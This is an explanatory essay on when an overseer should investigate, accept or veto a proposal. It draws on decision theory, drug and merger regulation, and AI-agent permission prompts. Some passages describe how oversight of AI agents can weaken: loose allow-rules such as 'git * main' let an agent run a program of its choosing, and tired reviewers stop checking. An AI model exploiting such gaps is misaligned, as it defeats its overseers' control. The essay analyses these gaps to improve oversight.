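# When an overseer should investigate a proposal before accepting or vetoing it

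## The overseer's three options

An overseer is a person, public body or computer system with the power to allow or stop what another party proposes. A proposal is an action, design or result that takes effect only if the overseer accepts it or does not veto it in time. An engineer supervising an AI agent is an overseer, and so are the agencies that review company mergers and new drugs. The overseer can accept the proposal, veto it, or investigate it, which means spending resources to learn about it before deciding.

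An overseer must have real power to change what it oversees. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to set school grades in 2020. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change the algorithm, so it gave advice without providing oversight.

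An overseer who doesn't investigate still has to accept or veto the proposal. This default verdict rests on what the overseer already believes about proposals of that kind, and it can be wrong in two ways. The overseer can accept a proposal that turns out to be bad, which is a missed harm, or veto one that would have been good, which is a false veto. False vetoes are usually harder to notice afterwards because the benefits of a vetoed proposal never appear.

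### A command, a merger and a drug

In Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, an AI agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent pauses before many actions and shows the user a prompt. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a command that runs a project's tests. The user can approve the command once, approve it and not be asked again about commands of that form, approve it and switch to a mode where a classifier reviews actions instead, or reject it. The prompt has no option for investigating, so the user does that by leaving it unanswered and reading the command, or the code behind it, while the agent waits.

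Merger review is slower. US law requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares this work with the Department of Justice, the reviewing agency can end the wait early, let it run out, or send a "second request" for documents and data. After a second request, the companies cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and then waited again, typically for another 30 days. The agency can then drop the matter, negotiate changes, or ask a court to block the deal, so it needs a judge's approval to veto.

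In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already widely used in Europe. The file went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency the month before. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors chose the newest reviewer because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. The law gave her sixty days, after which approval was automatic. A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey each found gaps in the file. On November 10, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she sent Merrell a letter declaring the application incomplete. This neither approved nor rejected the application, and it restarted the sixty days.

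By the autumn of 1961 health officials abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and thousands of cases eventually came to light. The United States never approved the drug, but FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that the agency identified 17 American cases and learned that Merrell had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without the agency's knowledge. An overseer's delay protects people only if the proposal is not carried out before the overseer decides.

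### The price of investigating and the meaning of silence

Investigation takes labour, and the amount grows over time. Kelsey remembered the thalidomide application as four volumes, each about the size of a big-city phone book; by the time of her interview, applications ran to 150 or 200 volumes. Investigation also takes attention away from other proposals. In 1960 the FDA had twelve or thirteen medical officers for all new drug applications, and several of them worked half-time. Finally, investigation takes time, which delays the benefits of a good merger or a good drug. After Congress tightened the drug law in 1962, Americans argued for two decades over whether it had slowed their access to medicines.

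During a delay, evidence can also turn up that the overseer did nothing to produce. Early in 1961, while the application was still on hold, Kelsey came across a doctor's letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time.

If the overseer does nothing, the rules determine whether the proposal is accepted or vetoed. Inaction lets a merger proceed. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that the waiting period expires at 11:59 pm on the thirtieth day, with no formal notice of clearance. Inaction also meant acceptance for a new drug from 1938 until the 1962 amendments required the FDA to make an affirmative decision. Today's rule, in *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* in the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, forbids a company to market a drug before the date of approval,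 so inaction is now a veto. The FDA's rule for clinical trials is the opposite. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a hold. Lawmakers and regulators may have tolerated the difference because a trial exposes few people to the drug and doctors watch them closely. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code defaults to a veto in unattended runs, denying any call that needs approval unless the user has arranged for that approval beforehand.

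The rule on silence settles what happens when nobody chooses, so it is separate from the overseer's default, which is the option the overseer would choose. The rule matters most when the overseer has too much to do. Neglected files lead to missed harms if silence means acceptance, and to delays and false vetoes if silence means veto. The FDA knew in 1960 that it could miss a deadline. Reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, and Kelsey understood that the agency had missed the deadline once.

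### Four grounds for accepting

An overseer may accept a proposal because she understands why it works, because she has checked its results, because it comes with a certificate, or because the proposer has a good record. In practice, most decisions combine these reasons, and the thalidomide file shows that they can support very different decisions.

Thalidomide had a record, having been on the European market since about 1957, and Kelsey suspected that Merrell's application was so poor because the company expected easy approval. It also had results from animals, which had swallowed large doses without ill effect. The human evidence was weaker. Kelsey recalled about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. The pharmacologist raised an objection that depended on understanding how the drug behaved in the body. Animals absorb thalidomide poorly, and if little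 of it had got into their bodies, their survival was weak evidence about a patient who absorbed more. The animal results were correct, so a reviewer who only checked them would have been too reassured.

A certificate is evidence that lets an overseer verify a claim without understanding why it is true. The clearest example is a machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies every step. The proof establishes only the stated claim, so the overseer still has to judge whether that claim is the one that matters.

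Using a record takes little effort because one record covers many proposals. In a report on AI agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that people cannot approve each action as agents' tasks grow longer, and that developers should use data on past performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. But a record covers only past proposals, and the next one may be of a new kind.

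Understanding a proposal takes the most effort of the three options, and an overseer can mistake having an explanation for understanding. The EDPS report describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. When a machine-learning system gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily readable explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. They had an explanation but did not understand the recommendation. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish auditability, whether someone can reconstruct what an agent did, from legibility, whether someone can understand it. A complete log only lets an overseer reconstruct what the agent did.

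Even when an overseer could reach a verdict without understanding a proposal, one reason to understand it is that the overseer can then amend it. An antitrust agency that knows which part of a merger would damage competition can negotiate a consent agreement that deals with that part and let the rest go through. Some agent software also allows amendments. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the human approve, edit or reject each action. In Claude Code, a user who refuses an action can attach a comment, which the agent receives as the reason before carrying on with the task. A refusal without a comment, on a prompt from the main conversation, ends the agent's turn. The user has to know what was wrong with the action to write a useful comment.

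The other reason is that understanding one proposal helps the overseer judge later ones. Claude Code users can write rules that allow commands in advance, with an asterisk for the part of a command that may vary. For the version-control program git, the rule `git log *` allows only commands that display history. The rule `git * main` also allows an option that makes git run a program of the agent's choosing, though it looks about as narrow. An overseer who knows how git reads its commands can tell these rules apart, which is impossible from watching ten harmless git commands, and can then stop reviewing a whole group of similar requests.

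US drug law allows the overseer to accept a proposal that passes every check even if nobody can explain it. Under the regulations, a drug must meet standards for safety, effectiveness, manufacturing and labelling, but the applicant doesn't have to explain why it works. Thalidomide might have passed under these rules. An article in *Regulation*, the magazine of the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who thought even the 1962 amendments would not have kept the drug off the market. They argued that the strain of rodent needed to reveal the damage was not in common use, and that an application of average size might have covered too few newborns to show it. This is a guess, and Kelsey's team did find grounds for delay with the science of 1960, but birth defects were not among the grounds she recalled from that first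 review.

Passing the checks is therefore evidence only about harms that the checks could have caught. A reviewer who understood how thalidomide acts in the body might have noticed which test was missing. Such understanding helps little when a proposal will run only under the conditions of the test, as with a command confined to a disposable copy of a project, but it helps a lot when millions of people will use a product in ways no trial covered.

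### The oversight gap

AI increases the number of proposals and makes them harder to understand, often at the same time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) studies this for AI systems that do AI research. In the paper, an actor has oversight of a process to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. The oversight gap is the oversight needed minus the oversight achieved.

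Companies need more oversight when automated researchers produce more code and experiments per week than people did, when they make more mistakes, and when faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Companies achieve less oversight when results become harder to follow, when they employ fewer researchers, or when the remaining researchers lose the close knowledge of a codebase that comes from working on it. AI systems can also narrow the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved, because they leave fuller logs than people do, can help with reviewing, and may come to make fewer errors than the researchers they replace. Chan and colleagues do not say whether the gap will grow or shrink overall. They propose fourteen measurements. The most direct is the share of AI-produced work that proves defective, broken down by how much oversight it received. They rate it the most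 laborious of the oversight measurements they recommend to companies.

They also distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight achieved. A company can have skilled reviewers and good tools and still skip the review to save money or time. Individual reviewers gradually start skipping reviews too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster than people can review and the people, tired or too trusting, stop checking properly.

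In research on policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes the more radical argument that when a general-purpose AI system takes over an analyst's reasoning, checking it properly means doing the analysis again, so an agency cannot fully have both the labour savings and the human check. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly complained in 1983, in a passage the EDPS report quotes, that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor it. The argument is strong where repeating the work is the only way to check it, but it fails where checking takes much less work than producing, as with a machine-checked proof. How far it applies in practice depends largely on how many proposals can be put in a form that is easy to check.

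### Deciding without investigating

Let p be the probability that a proposal is bad, G the gain from accepting it if it is good, and L the loss from accepting it if it is bad. Count a veto as zero, so that G and L measure how much better or worse things turn out than if the overseer had refused. Accepting then brings G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, for an average result of

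(1 − p)G − pL.

The overseer should accept when this is above zero, that is, when G is greater than p(G + L). Dividing by G + L gives the rule:

**accept when p < G/(G + L), and otherwise veto.**

At the threshold, the expected loss from accepting a proposal, pL, equals the expected gain given up by vetoing it, (1 − p)G. If the possible gain and loss are equal, the threshold is one half. Suppose a command would save an engineer ten minutes if it works and destroy a day's work, 480 minutes, if it does not. The threshold is then 10/490, or about 2 per cent, so an engineer who thinks the risk is 5 per cent should refuse.

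The rule assumes that a loss twice as large is twice as bad, and that the overseer can estimate p. The second assumption fails first. If L is a million times G, acceptance requires p to be below about one in a million, and a record of a few hundred good proposals cannot show that p is that low.

An overseer can accept an unexplained proposal if the chance that it is bad is below a threshold, which falls as the possible loss grows relative to the possible gain. Suppose one proposal in ten is bad, good ones always pass the available checks, and bad ones pass 40 per cent of the time. About 4.3 per cent of the proposals that pass are then bad. If the loss would be ten times the gain, the threshold is about 9 per cent, so the overseer can accept a proposal that passes. If the loss would be fifty times the gain, the threshold is just under 2 per cent, so the overseer should veto the proposal or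 look further.

Investigating a proposal has a cost, c, usually measured per hour of review. The rule above omits c because it describes an overseer who does no reviewing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) presents a classic medical model with three corresponding options. A doctor can withhold a treatment, give it, or order a test first. The model has two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test only between them. For an overseer, the range for investigating lies around G/(G + L), where the default is least certain. This range narrows as c rises and disappears if c is high enough.

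## What an investigation is worth before it is made

Pauker and Kassirer's doctor orders a test only within a certain range of probabilities. To find the limits of such a range, an overseer has to put a value on an investigation before seeing its results. Value-of-information analysis does this by comparing how well she expects to do by deciding after the investigation with how well she expects to do by deciding now. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School worked out the method for business decisions in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In their book, the investigation was usually a sample, and the manager had to choose how large a sample to pay for.

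### Perfect and imperfect investigations

An overseer who decides now gets whichever is better, (1 − p)G − pL from accepting or zero from vetoing. If an investigation could tell her for certain whether the proposal was good, she would accept the good ones, veto the bad ones and average (1 − p)G. The difference is the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = (1 − p)G − max(0, (1 − p)G − pL).

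The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is pL when the default is to accept, because the overseer would avoid every missed harm, and (1 − p)G when the default is to veto, because the overseer would avoid every false veto. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) imagines buying such information from a clairvoyant. No investigation can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer, so an overseer can rule out any investigation that costs more than the EVPI without assessing its quality.

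Real reviews make mistakes. Let t be the share of bad proposals that a review flags, and f the share of good proposals that it flags wrongly. The expected value of the review is then

max(0, (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − t)L) + max(0, (1 − p)fG − ptL) − max(0, (1 − p)G − pL).

The two added terms are the overseer's expected payoffs after a clean result and after a flag, each weighted by the probability of that result. The subtracted term is her expected payoff if she decides now. The review is worth making if its value exceeds its cost, c.

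An overseer's current expectations already reflect everything she knows, so the same review can be worth a lot to one overseer and nothing to another. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a signal could add to the information that already shows in someone's decisions. In tests on chest X-rays, deepfake detection and predictions of reoffending, AI models of similar accuracy could differ in how much they added to human judgement. By the same reasoning, a second reviewer who flags the same proposals as the first for the same reasons adds nothing, however accurate both may be.

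### A worked example

Suppose a good proposal brings 1 and a bad one costs 9, so that the overseer should accept without review when p is below 10 per cent. A review flags 80 per cent of bad proposals and 10 per cent of good ones. If p is 8 per cent, the default is to accept, and 1,000 such proposals would divide like this:

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 92 | 64 |
| Clean | 828 | 16 |

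Accepting all 1,000 proposals gains 920 and loses 720, a net gain of 200, or 0.20 per proposal. An overseer with perfect information would avoid the entire loss, so perfect information is worth 0.72 per proposal. Accepting only the proposals that the review finds clean gains 828 and loses 144, a net gain of 684, or 0.684 per proposal. The review is therefore worth 0.684 − 0.20 = 0.484 per proposal, about two thirds of the value of perfect information.

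If p is 50 per cent, the default is to veto. Of 1,000 proposals, the review now passes 450 good ones and 100 bad ones. Accepting these would gain 450 and lose 900, so the overseer should veto them too. A clean result cuts the risk from 50 per cent to 18 per cent, but that is still above the 10 per cent threshold for accepting. The review is worth nothing here because the overseer should veto whatever the result, although perfect information would be worth 0.50 per proposal.

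The review is also worth nothing when p is very low, because a flag is then so likely to be a false alarm that the overseer should accept anyway. It has positive value only when p is between about 1.4 and 33 per cent. If the review costs 0.05, it is worth making only between about 2.1 and 31.5 per cent. Its value peaks at 0.63 when p is 10 per cent, where the overseer is indifferent between accepting and vetoing. If the review costs more than 0.63, she should never make it.

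### Why some result has to change the decision

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything known about the race to one based only on the jockey. If each figure correctly reflects its own evidence, it is hard to say why one is better. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered that someone who acts on more evidence can expect to do at least as well as someone who acts on less, provided the extra evidence is free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof and finds the same idea in three earlier works: an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The argument also applies to an overseer deciding whether to investigate a proposal.

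1. When she decides, she takes the option with the higher expected result, given what she then believes.
2. Her possible beliefs after the review average out to her belief before it. In the example, a clean result comes 84.4 per cent of the time and leaves a risk of 1.9 per cent, while a flag comes 15.6 per cent of the time and leaves a risk of 41 per cent. The weighted average is 8 per cent, where she started.
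3. For a fixed choice, the expected result rises or falls in a straight line with p. If she would accept whatever the review found, her expected results after the review therefore average out to her expected result now, and she has gained nothing.
4. If some finding would make a veto better, she gains by switching in that case. In every other case she does what she would have done anyway, and loses nothing.

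Evidence therefore has value only if at least one possible result would make her present choice the worse one. The key step in Good's algebra is that choosing the best option separately for each result, and then adding up, can never give less than choosing one option for all of them. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. They use the term "confidence set" for the set of beliefs at which the present choice stays best. For the overseer at 8 per cent, this set is every probability up to 10 per cent.

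The proof assumes that investigating uses no resources and has no effect except to inform. A merger review that takes months violates this assumption because the delay changes what the deal is worth. Evidence can also be worth gathering because it leads to an amendment or changes a later verdict, even if the verdict on this proposal stays the same. A calculation that considers only whether to accept or veto this proposal omits that value.

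### Higher stakes and the range worth reviewing

For a free review, the ends of the range have a simple form in odds, the chance that a proposal is bad divided by the chance that it is good:

lowest odds = (f/t) × (G/L), highest odds = ((1 − f)/(1 − t)) × (G/L).

Multiplying both G and L by ten leaves these limits where they were. Higher stakes matter only because they make the cost of the review smaller by comparison. With the cost fixed at 0.05, the range in the example changes as follows:

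| Gain if good | Loss if bad | Review when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.2% and 14.8% |
| 1 | 9 | 2.1% and 31.5% |
| 10 | 90 | 1.4% and 33.1% |
| 100 | 900 | 1.4% and 33.3% |

The range of proposals worth reviewing widens mostly while the stakes are still low. Above a certain level of stakes, only a better review can widen it further. A review that flagged 95 per cent of bad proposals, with the same rate of false alarms, would raise the upper limit from 33 to 67 per cent. At p = 0.5, where the weaker review was worth nothing, the better one would be worth 0.225.

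If only the loss grows, the range of risks at which a review is useful moves down. With G still 1 and L at 90, a free review is useful between about 0.14 and 4.8 per cent. The overseer should now immediately veto a proposal with an 8 per cent risk, which was worth reviewing when the loss was 9, because a clean result would leave a risk of 1.9 per cent and the overseer can accept only about 1.1. When the review is of limited quality, some more dangerous proposals therefore need no review, although people often assume that they need more scrutiny.

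### What a cursory review is worth

The example compares a full review with no review, but an overseer can also review a proposal briefly, and the first few minutes may be worth much less than their share of the full value. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave conditions under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates them. The possible states of the world and the possible results of the investigation are both finite in number. The chance of each result changes smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. The best decision also changes continuously, starting from a single choice that doesn't depend on the result. Under these conditions, the value of information starts out flat, so if information is ever worth something, its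 value must rise faster later, giving increasing returns over some range. Economists call this a nonconcavity. Because of it, nobody buys a small quantity of information at a constant price per unit, and as the price falls, demand jumps from nothing to a substantial amount.

Suppose an overseer can only accept or veto a proposal, and she accepts unless the risk that it is bad is above 10 per cent. She currently puts that risk at 8 per cent. If a skim flags 12 per cent of bad proposals and 10 per cent of good ones, a flag raises the risk to only about 9.4 per cent. She would still accept, so the skim is worth nothing even if it's free. If she vetoed flagged proposals anyway, she would lose slightly more by refusing good proposals than she saved by stopping bad ones. With false alarms at 10 per cent, the skim has to catch more than about 12.8 per cent of bad proposals to have any value.

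Several reviews can be valuable together even when one alone is worthless, as it is for the proposal at 50 per cent. If the reviews make their mistakes independently, two clean results lower the risk to 4.7 per cent, which is low enough to accept. Two reviews together are worth 0.225, and a third brings the total to about 0.33. Ordering them one at a time and stopping early would save some reviews. Howard found a similar effect with different kinds of information. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anywhere from 0 to 2. Learning its costs would add 1/96 to its expected profit and learning the rival bid would add 27/96, but learning both would add 29/96, more than the sum of the separate gains.

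The Radner and Stiglitz result does not apply to an overseer close to indifference, because almost any evidence will lead her to favour one option. De Lara and Gossner illustrate this with someone deciding whether to insure a valuable possession and how much cover to buy. With their numbers, the owner should buy insurance once the chance of loss passes about 33.4 per cent. Well below that point, evidence that slightly changes the estimated risk is worth nothing. Exactly at that point, its value is proportional to the size of the change. Above it, the owner adjusts the amount of cover a little, and the value grows with the square of the change, so it is close to nothing for small changes.

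The value of a brief investigation also depends on how evidence arrives. De Lara and Gossner calculate that when evidence comes in a steady trickle, the first moments of investigation have no value to someone who has settled on a choice. When it comes as occasional discoveries, they calculate that the first moments do have value if a single discovery would be enough to change the decision. Skimming an agent's command for an option that deletes files usually finds nothing, but finding one would be enough to decide. Skimming the same command for a general impression of its quality produces a steady trickle of evidence instead.

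Chade and Schlee collect other exceptions. A test that has a small chance of revealing the whole truth, and otherwise reveals nothing, has value from the start. A sample measured by its number of observations may too, since the first few can move beliefs quickly. They conclude that the conditions for a worthless first step are strong, but that increasing returns of some kind are hard to rule out. In one of their examples, each further observation is worth more than the one before. If the first unit of information has a positive marginal cost and no marginal value, relabelling the units can't make a small purchase worthwhile.

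The value of an investigation depends largely on how well the investigator chooses the evidence. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) measures the amount of information by how far it can be expected to move beliefs. If the investigator uses each amount in the most useful way, the first unit is always worth something, and returns never increase. If the investigator uses it in the least useful way, the first unit is almost always worthless. The results differ because a good investigator can choose a small chance of decisive evidence over the certainty of a little weak evidence. In the 50 per cent example, an overseer who can make only as many reviews as there are proposals gains nothing by reviewing each proposal once. If she picks half of them at random, reviews those twice and vetoes the rest, she gains about 0.11 per proposal.

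A cursory review is easiest to defend when the overseer is nearly undecided or is looking for something specific that would change her mind. An overseer who expects to approve nearly every proposal and takes a quick look at each one meets neither condition.

### "Only in research"

Health economists have built value-of-information analysis into health technology assessment, the work of advising a health service on which drugs, devices and procedures to pay for. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) gives this advice. Because the budget is limited, paying for a new treatment takes money from other patients' care. Analysts therefore estimate the treatment's net health effect, which is the health it adds minus the health those other patients lose. A treatment counts as cost-effective if its expected net health effect is positive.

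NICE can do more than approve or reject a treatment. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) describes two other verdicts. Under "only in research", patients can have the treatment only as part of a suitable study. Under "approval with research", everyone eligible can have it while the research goes on. Between 1999 and early 2007, NICE used "only in research" in sixteen recommendations, about 4 per cent of the total. An engineer makes a similar decision on a small scale by first running an agent's command on a disposable copy of a project.

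The extra verdicts are useful because approval can remove the chance to investigate. Once doctors can prescribe a treatment freely, few patients have a reason to enter a trial that might assign them to the old one, and the manufacturer has less reason to pay for it. Suppose 1,000 patients a year need a treatment that gives each of them one unit of net health if it works as hoped and takes one away if it doesn't, and that the chance of failure is 40 per cent. Approving it now would gain an average of 0.2 units per patient. A trial that settled the question would raise this to 0.6, but it would take three years and could not run alongside general approval. Waiting would lose 600 units across the first 3,000 patients, and the trial's result would then gain 400 units a year. Leaving aside the cost of the trial, these gains would make up for the loss four and a half years after the trial began.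 If a better treatment is likely to arrive sooner than that, NICE should approve now, even though the information is valuable.

Claxton and colleagues turn such reasoning into seven questions. They ask whether the treatment is expected to be cost-effective, whether approval commits money that can't be recovered, whether more research seems worthwhile, whether that research could go ahead alongside approval, whether time will settle other uncertainties, such as a coming fall in price, whether the benefits of research exceed its costs, and whether the benefits of approval exceed its costs. The right decision can be "only in research" for a treatment that is expected to be cost-effective, even when the research could proceed after approval, if the hospital must first buy expensive equipment that would be useless if approval were later reversed. It can be "approval with research" for a treatment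 that is not expected to be cost-effective, if only widespread use can produce the evidence and that evidence is worth more than the health lost in getting it.

*Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) works through the case of enhanced external counterpulsation, a non-invasive procedure that relieves the chest pain of chronic stable angina. Britain's public research programme for health technology commissioned the assessment, though the procedure never went to NICE for a verdict. The analysts compared the procedure plus standard therapy with standard therapy alone. Trial evidence suggested that patients had a better quality of life 12 months later, but it did not settle how much longer the benefit lasted, so the analysts formally elicited judgements about its duration. The method helps in choosing what to investigate. If the verdict depends on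 whether relief lasts one year or many, another 12-month trial could confirm the known benefit very precisely without changing the verdict. *Unifying Research and Reimbursement Decisions*, a later article, applies the same seven questions to this procedure and to the drug clopidogrel.

Critics can object that "only in research" denies most patients a treatment that may already be known to work better than the old one, with only the size of the advantage in doubt. Claxton and colleagues reply that the verdict helps some patients and harms none compared with rejecting the treatment. They accept that it denies some patients a better treatment they would get if it were approved, but argue that approval might harm other patients, whom nobody can identify, by taking money from their care.

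"Approval with research" has a more practical weakness because the manufacturer may never do the research. NICE would then have only the evidence on which it approved the treatment, and withdrawing approval would look arbitrary and unfair to patients. Claxton and colleagues report that NICE had no credible way to enforce the research requirement. An overseer who plans to accept now and investigate later should therefore decide beforehand what to do if the investigation never happens.

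### When the probabilities are guesses

All of these calculations depend on p, and an overseer often has little more than a guess at it. A guess may be enough to decide whether to investigate. In the main example, a review costing 0.05 is worthwhile when p is anywhere from 2.1 to 31.5 per cent, so an overseer who thinks the risk is about 8 per cent would still be right to review if the true risk were a third of that or three times as high. For a single decision, only her average estimate of p matters. If she thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 2 or 14 per cent, she should act as she would at 8.

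She also can't avoid guessing p. If she accepts without investigating, she is acting as though p were below 2.1 per cent, and if she vetoes without investigating, she is acting as though it were above 31.5 per cent. If she writes her guess down, a colleague can at least dispute it.

An overseer who distrusts any single estimate of p can use a range and judge each plan by its worst case. Suppose she is only willing to say that p lies between 5 and 20 per cent. Accepting without review could then average as little as −1, so she would veto and get zero. Accepting only after a clean result averages at least 0.36, so the review is worth 0.36 to her before its cost. Whitmeyer shows that returns don't increase for such a cautious decision-maker either, if the investigator chooses the evidence well.

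Errors about the review's reliability are more dangerous. Suppose p is 20 per cent and the overseer believes that the review catches 80 per cent of bad proposals. She expects to gain 0.36 per proposal by accepting those it doesn't flag instead of vetoing everything. If the review actually catches only 40 per cent, she loses an average of 0.36 per proposal. Good's proof doesn't rule out this loss, because it shows only that free evidence can't make her worse off by her own estimates, including her estimate of how reliable the evidence is. The catch rate is easier to check than p, because the overseer can slip proposals she knows to be bad in among the others and count how many the reviewers flag.

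## The cost and value of thinking a proposal through

A trial or a test gives the overseer new evidence. Often, though, she has the whole proposal in front of her and still can't tell whether it is good. Suppose an AI agent has changed two files in a payment system. One file writes amounts of money and the other reads them, and the change works only if both use the same unit, dollars or cents. The overseer has both files on her screen, but she has to trace a file's calculations for an hour to find out which unit it uses. Until she does, either unit seems equally likely in each file, so her p is one half, even though she already has all the information she needs to settle the question.

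Standard value-of-information analysis can't represent the overseer's position because it assumes logical omniscience, which means that a person's probabilities already reflect every logical consequence of what she knows. The text of the two files determines whether the units match, so an omniscient overseer would put p at 0 or 1 and gain nothing from tracing the code. Leonard Savage raised this problem against his own theory in 1967, in a passage that Icard discusses in *The Algorithmic Mind* (2014). To comply with the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. A sensible gambler would compute it only if the expected gain exceeded the cost. If naming the digit correctly wins $100, a guess is worth $10 on average, so computing the digit is worth at most $90.

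Philosophers are still trying to solve the problem of logical omniscience. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) represents one state of mind with a family of probability assignments, so that different obvious logical facts become available to a person as their attention shifts. Icard argues that decision theory can help an overseer judge how much deliberation is worthwhile without solving this problem first.

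### The value of computation

Rational metareasoning, a theory from artificial intelligence, treats each step of thought as an act with a price. I. J. Good proposed in 1968 to control a chess program's search in this way, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the theory its standard form in 1991. They defined a value of computation (VOC), which Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, describes as analogous to Howard's value of information, except that the information comes from thinking. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a single step as

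VOC = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost of the step.

Here b stands for the thinker's present beliefs and b′ for her beliefs after the step. U(a | b) is the payoff she expects from act a given those beliefs, "max" picks the best act, and E averages over the beliefs she might end up with. For an overseer choosing between accepting and vetoing, with p′ as the risk she would see after the step, this becomes

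VOC = E[max(0, (1 − p′)G − p′L)] − max(0, (1 − p)G − pL) − c.

She should keep thinking while some step has a positive value, and otherwise decide.

In the payment example, suppose a good change gains 1, a bad one loses 9, and each hour of tracing subtracts 0.1. If she decides now, she will veto, which is worth 0. After an hour on the first file she will know that it uses, say, cents, but the second file is still as likely to use dollars as cents. The chance that the change is bad stays at one half whatever she finds, so the first hour alone is worth −0.1. Two hours would settle the question. Half the time she would then accept a good change, for an average gain of 0.5, and subtracting 0.2 for the two hours leaves 0.3.

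Russell and Wefald's full definition covers this case. It defines a step's value as the improvement from taking that step and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of that step and the later ones. The first hour is worth 0.3 by that definition. People use the single-step formula because it is much easier to calculate.

### The ideal stopping time

When thinking improves a decision gradually, the overseer can look for the best total time instead of valuing one step after another. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, take the example of a doctor who needs a diagnosis while the patient gets worse. They suppose that after t seconds of reasoning the decision is worth 1 − e^(−kt), so that it approaches its full value of 1 quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The constant k sets the speed. Each second of delay costs c, which makes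 the net value

1 − e^(−kt) − ct.

The marginal gain from thinking is k·e^(−kt). It falls as time passes, and the ideal moment to stop is when it equals the marginal cost, c:

t* = ln(k/c)/k.

With k at 0.1 and the cost of delay, c, at 0.04, the doctor should think for 9.16 seconds. If c doubles to 0.08, the ideal thinking time falls to 2.23 seconds, and the net value of the decision falls from 0.23 to 0.02. If c is at least as large as k, the doctor should act at once.

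The condition reliably identifies the best thinking time only if the marginal gain from thinking keeps falling. In the payment example, nothing improves during the first hour, so the marginal gain starts below the marginal cost, yet the overseer should think for two hours. Horvitz and Breese warn that in such cases one may have to compare several possible amounts of thinking to find the best. They also consider time spent planning how to solve a problem, which can raise k. An overseer plans in this way when she decides which files to read before reading any. The share of the total time that should go to planning depends on the problem and ranges from almost none to a large share.

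### When to stop deliberating

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) studies a thinker who has to answer a question with two possible answers, such as whether a share price will go up or down. An overseer deciding whether a proposal is good faces the same problem if she regards accepting a harmful proposal and vetoing a good one as equally bad.

1. **Belief.** Let θ be the probability that the first answer is right. The thinker doesn't know θ, so she holds a beta distribution over it, a curve that two numbers, α and β, describe completely. Her probability for the first answer is α/(α + β). At (1, 1), every value of θ is equally likely.
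2. **Thinking.** Each step costs λ and produces one piece of evidence. With probability α/(α + β) it favours the first answer and adds 1 to α. Otherwise it adds 1 to β.
3. **Stopping.** She gives the answer with the larger number, and gains 1 if she is right or loses 1 if she is wrong. Her expected payoff is twice her probability of being right, minus 1.
4. **Limit.** She can take at most 29 steps.

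Suppose she starts at (1, 1), where stopping has an expected value of 0. One step takes her to (2, 1) or (1, 2), where she is right with probability 2/3 and the expected value of stopping is 1/3. From (2, 1), a second step leads to (3, 1) with probability 2/3, where the expected value is 1/2, and to (2, 2) with probability 1/3, where it is 0. The average is still 1/3, because the second step can at most produce a tie, which wouldn't change her answer. A third step could break the tie.

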